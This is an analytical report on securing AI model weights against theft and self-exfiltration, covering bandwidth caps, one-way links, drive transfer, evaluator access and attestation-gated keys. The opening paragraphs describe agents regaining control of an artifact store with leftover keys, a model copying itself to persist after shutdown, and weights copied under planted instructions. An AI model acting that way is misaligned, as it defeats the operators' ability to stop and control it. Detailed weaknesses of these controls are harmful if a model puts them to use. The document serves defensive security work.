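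National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* places the warning about copying among measures against persistence, meaning ways an agent could keep operating after its operator tries to stop it. So the agencies are worried about a model copying itself out of reach, as well as about someone stealing it. The transfer from trainers to rollout workers, which runs 100 times a day, is a channel through which a model could copy itself. This is another reason to keep the software that adds machines to a run well away from anything a model's actions can affect.

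Single-use infrastructure would have helped in OpenAI's incident, because the agents that regained control of Artifactory on July 19 used key material that earlier agents, running on a different model, had left in its cache. An allowlist alone would have done less, because the containers already had no direct internet access and the list would have had to include the package service that failed. The monitored gateway is probably more useful than the allowlist.

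The agencies also suggest placing canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits. Each bucket could hold a dummy checkpoint that no job has a reason to read, at almost no cost. After an incident, the document recommends that developers preserve weights and environments as far as an investigation needs them. This conflicts with the wish to delete a dangerous model, and keeping them in storage that no running system can read seems the best compromise.

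The TechRadar article criticizes the guidance for omitting identities and access tokens from the layers it names for monitoring, which are the model, the software around it, the host and the network. The author's company sells security products, but the point is a good one. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents on July 19 was about unusual use of identities. For checkpoints, too, the clearest early sign of trouble is often a role reading something it has never read before.

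Another limit is that the document deals with uninstructed actions, and it treats an action as instructed if an outsider caused it with hidden text. An agent that copies weights because of a planted instruction would fall outside the document's main category. The damage would be the same, so a developer shouldn't build separate defenses for the two cases.

### Access for outside evaluators

The guidance also tells developers to work with independent auditors and evaluators, who need access to the model. They can call it through an API, work on the developer's premises, or receive a copy of the weights.

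| Access | What leaves the developer's accounts | Effect on isolation |
|---|---|---|
| API | Answers | One more credential outside the company |
| On-site work | Notes and results the developer has cleared | A few more people who see sensitive material |
| Copy of the weights | The checkpoint | The developer no longer controls that copy |

An API adds the least risk, because a thief who steals a credential can only use the model, and the developer can cancel the credential. It also gives the evaluator the least information. An evaluator outside the company can't see which checkpoint is answering and may not see the model's reasoning.

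METR's work at OpenAI is the best-documented recent example of on-site access. Three researchers spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. This was so much text that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of free API credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. The arrangement weakened isolation only slightly but reduced METR's independence somewhat more, because OpenAI chose the data and had a say in what the public could read.

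METR now wants deeper access for such investigations. According to The Decoder, it would like independent researchers to find out whether misbehavior can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, which could take weeks or months. The researchers would probably have to run intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model, and an API to a single model isn't enough for that. Sending dozens of unreleased checkpoints to a small nonprofit would be reckless, so the researchers would have to work inside the protected zone.

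Giving an evaluator a copy of the weights is the hardest form of access to justify. The evaluator has to protect the copy as well as the developer would for as long as it exists, and the developer can't recall it if someone steals it. A government laboratory with secure facilities might be able to protect it that well, but few other evaluators could.

For most tests that need the weights, the evaluator can instead send its test program to the developer, who runs it in a sandbox in the zone and returns the results. The evaluator then has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model. A signed digest of the tested checkpoint helps because the evaluator can later compare it with the digest of the version that goes on sale. If the checkpoint was converted in between, the digests will differ, and the evaluator will need a signed record of the conversion to link them.

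## Bandwidth caps, one-way links and physical transfer

Permissions, signatures and protected zones all rely on software, which a skilled intruder may find a way around. A limit on how fast data can leave the network still applies when that happens, and it slows theft because even an intruder with full control of the machines has to send terabytes of weights through the outgoing connection.

### How long a theft takes

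The time *t* to remove a model, in seconds, depends on its size *S* in bytes and the outbound rate *r* in bits per second:

*t* = 8*S*/*r*

| Outbound rate | 2 TB (16-bit weights) | 0.5 TB (4-bit weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

A developer has to base the bandwidth cap on the smallest size to which a thief could compress the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports shrinking a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a sixteenth of its size with little loss of accuracy. The same ratio would cut a 185-day transfer to under 12 days.

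A bandwidth cap slows the theft of model weights even if nobody notices an alarm or reacts to it in time, which is why Thiergart and colleagues make it the last line of defense in the draft SL5 standard, behind traffic monitoring and incident response. The cap gives the developer more time to find an intruder, but it can't stop one who is never found. If the developer has a 2 percent chance of noticing the intruder on any given day, the chance that the intruder is still undetected after *d* days is 0.98^*d*, which is 69 percent after 18.5 days and about 2 percent after 185. An intruder who goes quiet whenever staff start investigating would have a better chance of staying undetected.

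The draft calls for hardware to enforce the limit. An intruder who gains the necessary permissions can change a cap set in an operating system or cloud console, but can't speed up a network port whose hardware has a maximum of 10 Mbit/s. Staff can also lock a separate limiting device so that it can be adjusted only in person. The limit must apply to the combined traffic of all exits, because ten exits at 1 Mbit/s let out as much data as one at 10 Mbit/s.

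### What has to fit under the cap

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists two advantages for the defender: the weights are large, and a model's operations and outputs are largely predictable. The attacker's main advantage is that users expect to call the model an enormous number of times a day, so the defender has to allow a large volume of outbound data.

A token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word, takes up roughly four bytes, so 1 Mbit/s carries about 31,000 tokens a second. That could be enough for a company's own researchers. A public service that sends a million tokens a second needs at least 32 Mbit/s, and at that rate 2 TB of data could leave in under six days. Images, audio and video would need far more bandwidth.

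Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce how much outbound bandwidth a developer needs. The developer can keep systems that exchange a lot of data inside the protected area, remove the model's hidden reasoning from answers before they leave, or send out summaries instead of raw results. A powerful model could also write only a high-level plan for an experiment, for less capable models outside to carry out. The draft leaves the bandwidth thresholds open, to be set according to the size of the model and the attacker the developer has in mind.

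### Why promotion is the hard case

The draft states its main assumption, that protected models must be much larger than anything that has to cross the boundary, and says a developer needs other controls if they aren't. The assumption fails in a promotion, because the model itself has to cross. With a 1 Mbit/s cap, transferring a 2 TB model would take 185 days, whether the developer was releasing it or a thief was stealing it.

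The developer could lift the cap for each release, but this is risky if the link can then carry more data than the release contains. Suppose the developer opens the link at 10 Gbit/s for 15 minutes to send a 0.5 TB release. The link can carry 1.1 TB in that time, so an intruder in the training environment could send a second compressed model alongside the approved one.

A limit on volume works better than a limit on time. The device at the boundary counts bytes and closes the link after 0.5 TB plus a small margin. Any stolen data then displaces part of the release, so the digest check in the serving environment fails. The link should also lead to a single fixed destination, because otherwise the stolen data could reach an outsider before the check fails.

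### Weight enclaves

The draft (version 0.1, March 2026) is stricter and requires each weight enclave to be in a single facility. A weight enclave is an isolated subnetwork that holds the protected weights and the systems that need direct access to them, including those for training, inference and fine-tuning. A developer may build several enclaves at different sites but may not connect them directly by network, and any transfer above the outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

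A developer with training and serving in the same enclave can move a checkpoint from one to the other without crossing the enclave's boundary, but only permissions then separate the serving machines from the training weights. Separate enclaves keep training and serving physically apart, but staff have to carry every release between them.

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a capable state, even with several certified encryption devices in a row. If nobody can, they write, the rule on physical media would severely limit or rule out training across several sites. Their one example of a workaround, which they call speculative, is to let each site do reinforcement learning separately and exchange the accumulated changes once a day on physical media. A run that now updates its rollout workers 100 times a day would have to work very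 differently, and the draft gives no evidence that it would train an equally good model.

### Carrying a checkpoint on a drive

For an occasional release, carrying a checkpoint on a drive is faster than it sounds. Writing 2 TB at one gigabyte per second takes 33 minutes, and reading it back takes the same. With a six-hour journey in between, the transfer takes about seven hours, an average of more than 600 megabits per second.

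The rule calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" without specifying them. NIST's catalogue has a family of controls for handling media, but version 0.1 doesn't adapt them, probably because it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. A sensible procedure starts with encrypting the release under a new key and sending that key by a separate route, so that someone who finds a lost drive can't read it. Two people then carry the drive in a sealed container. At the other end, a dedicated machine reads the drive, verifies the signatures and passes on only the files on the signed list.

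An 8 TB drive carrying a 0.5 TB release has room for several stolen models, so a second person should check everything on it before it leaves, or the developer should use a drive with little space to spare. A drive also contains a small processor and software, which an intruder could have altered to attack the machine that reads it. The drive must never return to training, both because of this risk and because reusing it would create a slow but workable channel back from the serving environment.

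### Links that carry data one way

A one-way link, or data diode, uses hardware to restrict transfer to one direction, as a push does with permissions. In a common design, one optical fiber joins a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source connected to the fiber, so no software fault can make it transmit over it.

Ordinary file transfers don't work over such a link, because the receiver normally confirms each portion and the sender repeats whatever went missing. A diode therefore needs a computer at each end that takes over this job:

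1. The sending computer accepts the complete file and cuts it into numbered packets.
2. It adds repair packets, which it calculates from the others. With 10 repair packets for every 100 data packets, a suitable code lets the receiver rebuild the group as long as any 100 of the 110 arrive.
3. It transmits at a fixed rate that the receiver is known to keep up with, since the receiver can't ask it to slow down.
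4. The receiving computer rebuilds the file and checks its signature and digests.

Even rare packet loss matters, because a checkpoint with a single missing packet fails its digest check. A 0.5 TB release is about 360 million packets of 1,400 bytes, so if one in a million goes missing, about 360 will be lost. If the sender transmits everything twice and losses are independent, the chance that any packet goes missing both times is below 0.04 percent. Real losses tend to come in bursts, when the receiver briefly falls behind, so the sender should leave a gap between the two copies.

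If the file still fails, somebody has to tell the sending side. Phoning an operator, who then repeats the transmission, is slow but safe, whereas an automatic message would create the return path that the diode was meant to remove.

With a diode from training into serving, an intruder in serving can't use the link to log in to training, ask for another checkpoint or send back a malicious file, even if a bucket policy is wrong. The diode protects only this link, so the intruder can still reach training through a login system or credential store that the two environments share. Adding a second diode to send error rates and logs back to training creates a two-way connection, and the returning data needs the same narrow format and checking as on any other return path.

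In a promotion, the diode lets data flow only from training to serving, which keeps intruders from getting into training through serving. Organizations with secret networks often point a diode the other way, so that data can enter but not leave. Because this diode points out of the more secret environment, an intruder who reached training some other way can send unreleased weights through it at full speed. The byte counter is therefore just as necessary here. The diode also doesn't protect the served copy, which an intruder can take out through serving's own connection to its users.

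### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's August 2026 design combines these ideas in a data center built only to run models. It divides the data center into strictly separated parts, joins them with one-way links, and uses mathematical proof to check the rules for passing data between them. Components have only the features they need, because an attacker might exploit any extra one. The design is meant to protect the model from alteration as well as theft.

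RAND thinks developers can build such a center now with proven technology. But it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim seems to be about the components rather than a finished facility. RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most uses, and recommends the center for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

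*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 slide presentation by Comer and Young, shows what such a choice means for users. To protect an AI data center from a nation-state, they chose fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, very few people on site, and a service that is intermittent and tolerates delay. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited potential. Comer works at RAND, but the slides don't connect this work to the August design.

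Monthly promotions would suit a center like this, since it rarely needs more data than a drive or a one-way link can deliver. They wouldn't suit a public chatbot, because its users expect an answer within seconds and its operators change the software all the time.

### What two cloud accounts can have of this

A developer cannot install a diode between two accounts at a public cloud provider, because no dedicated cable connects them. Both accounts use the same storage service, the same internal network and often the same physical machines, and the provider's software keeps them apart. NIST regards hardware separation as stronger than software separation, in a control that Thiergart and colleagues apply to AI accelerators and their host computers.

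A developer can still achieve partial isolation by removing network routes, allowing only pushes, and sending all other outbound traffic through one small machine with a low speed limit. It can then lock these settings with a policy from the central management account. An intruder inside a serving machine can't change the settings, but someone who controls the management account can, and a flaw in the provider's platform might allow them to be bypassed.

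A network speed limit doesn't cover everything that leaves a bucket. When a role requests a copy of a file to another account's bucket, the storage provider moves the data over its own network, so the data never passes through the developer's small machine. A bandwidth cap in the cloud therefore also needs a fixed list of permitted destination buckets, as replication does.

A developer that trains in its own building and serves from a cloud can get stronger isolation by placing the diode and the byte counter where the line leaves the building. The cloud provider's software then can't open a network path back into the training environment, even if the serving account is compromised.

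### Anthropic's limits since 2025

Anthropic introduced limits on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them preliminary and gives no rate. The company expected to lower the rates over time until even a thief who had broken into many of its systems could hardly remove the weights before someone noticed. It reported that setting the limits had already improved detection, because staff first had to find out what was leaving the network and why. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

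The company's August 2026 risk report still listed limits on outgoing bandwidth among the ten controls. The rate isn't public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether copying a model out would take hours or months. One of the redacted caveats may also apply to the rate.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that the company listed several possible projects in February 2026. One was a very small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security, to measure how much such precautions would reduce productivity. Anthropic had selected this project by April, but in May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

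The October 19 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is more encouraging. Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had put off most of the physical security in favor of other work, but it now plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic doesn't give a date or report how much productivity was lost in the prototypes, so this is weak evidence that the loss from isolation is acceptable. It also added goals for physical security because it is building more of its own data centers. If it trains or serves models there, it can enforce a bandwidth cap in hardware, which it can't do in a rented account.

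### Keys that only verified hardware receives

The other approach is to let the files travel freely but make them useless on the wrong machine. The developer encrypts the checkpoint, and a key service releases the key only to hardware that has proved what it is running. Security engineers call that proof attestation:

1. The developer encrypts the checkpoint with its own key and stores that key in the key service.
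2. When a serving machine starts, its processor computes digests of the firmware, the operating system and the serving program.
3. The processor signs these digests, together with a random number from the key service, using a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old proof.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the digests with a list of approved software.
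5. If they match, it sends the checkpoint key in a form that only this protected environment can open, and the machine decrypts the weights inside it.

An ordinary cloud encryption key works for any role with permission to use it, whatever software is running. If the key is released only to machines that pass attestation, a serving role with access to the bucket can decrypt the weights only on an approved machine. A copy forgotten in a transit account, a replica of an unreleased model or a drive lost in shipping then contains only encrypted data. Each checkpoint needs its own key, because otherwise a machine approved for one model could decrypt all of them.

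Anthropic describes this as one component of its effort to protect weights, and published a design for it with the security company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs. NVIDIA proposes it for models that run on a customer's premises, where the model's owner would keep control of the weights on hardware it doesn't own. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes work with Tinfoil on delivering encrypted weights to outside infrastructure. These companies have a product to sell or a model to protect, and their proposals aren't evidence that the method has prevented a theft.

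The weights have to be readable while the model runs, which gives attackers several ways to reach them. Attestation proves which program is running, but that program may still have a flaw that lets an intruder in. Jain and colleagues argue that confidential computing, the general name for these hardware protections, protects data in transit but doesn't stop an attacker who can read an accelerator's memory from rebuilding the model. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on the main processor, and that the security guarantees of commercial products exclude physical attacks. They also warn that an attacker could combine several permitted operations to extract data, which current hardware can't prevent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly says that keeping weights in secure hardware could make theft much harder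 but is "not a complete solution on its own".

The key service also becomes a target. Anyone who can add a program to the approved list can use that program to obtain the weights, so changing the list should require the same two approvals as a promotion. Attestation needs messages in both directions, which a diode prevents, so the service has to be on the serving side. It should hold keys only for released models. The developer has to keep it running at all hours, because without it a restarted machine can't load its model and an urgent rollback fails.

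### Delay, cost and remaining risk

For a 2 TB release, the options compare like this:

| Option | Delay | Main cost | What stays at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit account at 100 Gbit/s | About 5 minutes for two copies | Setting up and checking permissions | Mistakes in permissions, flaws in the provider's software |
| 1 Mbit/s cap without exceptions | 185 days | No practical way to promote | A thief who stays hidden for months |
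| One-way link at 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes, or 53 if sent twice | Special hardware, and a site the developer controls | The served copy, and anything an intruder in training sends out |
| Encrypted drive | About 7 hours | Two people's time for each delivery | Insiders, altered drives, the served copy |
| Key release to verified hardware | Little beyond the transfer | Suitable machines, and upkeep of the approved list | Weights in memory, flaws in approved software, physical attacks |

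A developer that rents everything from a cloud provider should probably start with key release, which works with its existing transfers and limits the damage from forgotten copies. A developer with its own training site gets more from a one-way link with a byte counter, because that permanently closes the path from serving back to training. In both cases, a cap on data leaving serving is worthwhile, since nothing else in the table slows the theft of the served copy once an intruder can read it. The cap will be loose for a public service and can be much tighter for a model that only staff use.

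Delivering drives to a single destination takes little staff time. Twelve releases a year, each occupying two people for seven hours, take 168 hours. Ten destinations take 1,680 hours, about one full-time job, which a company that spends billions on computing could easily afford. The delay is harder to accept, because a model found to be faulty after release may need replacing at ten sites within the hour. Each site would therefore have to keep an encrypted copy of the previous version, with its key ready in the local key service.
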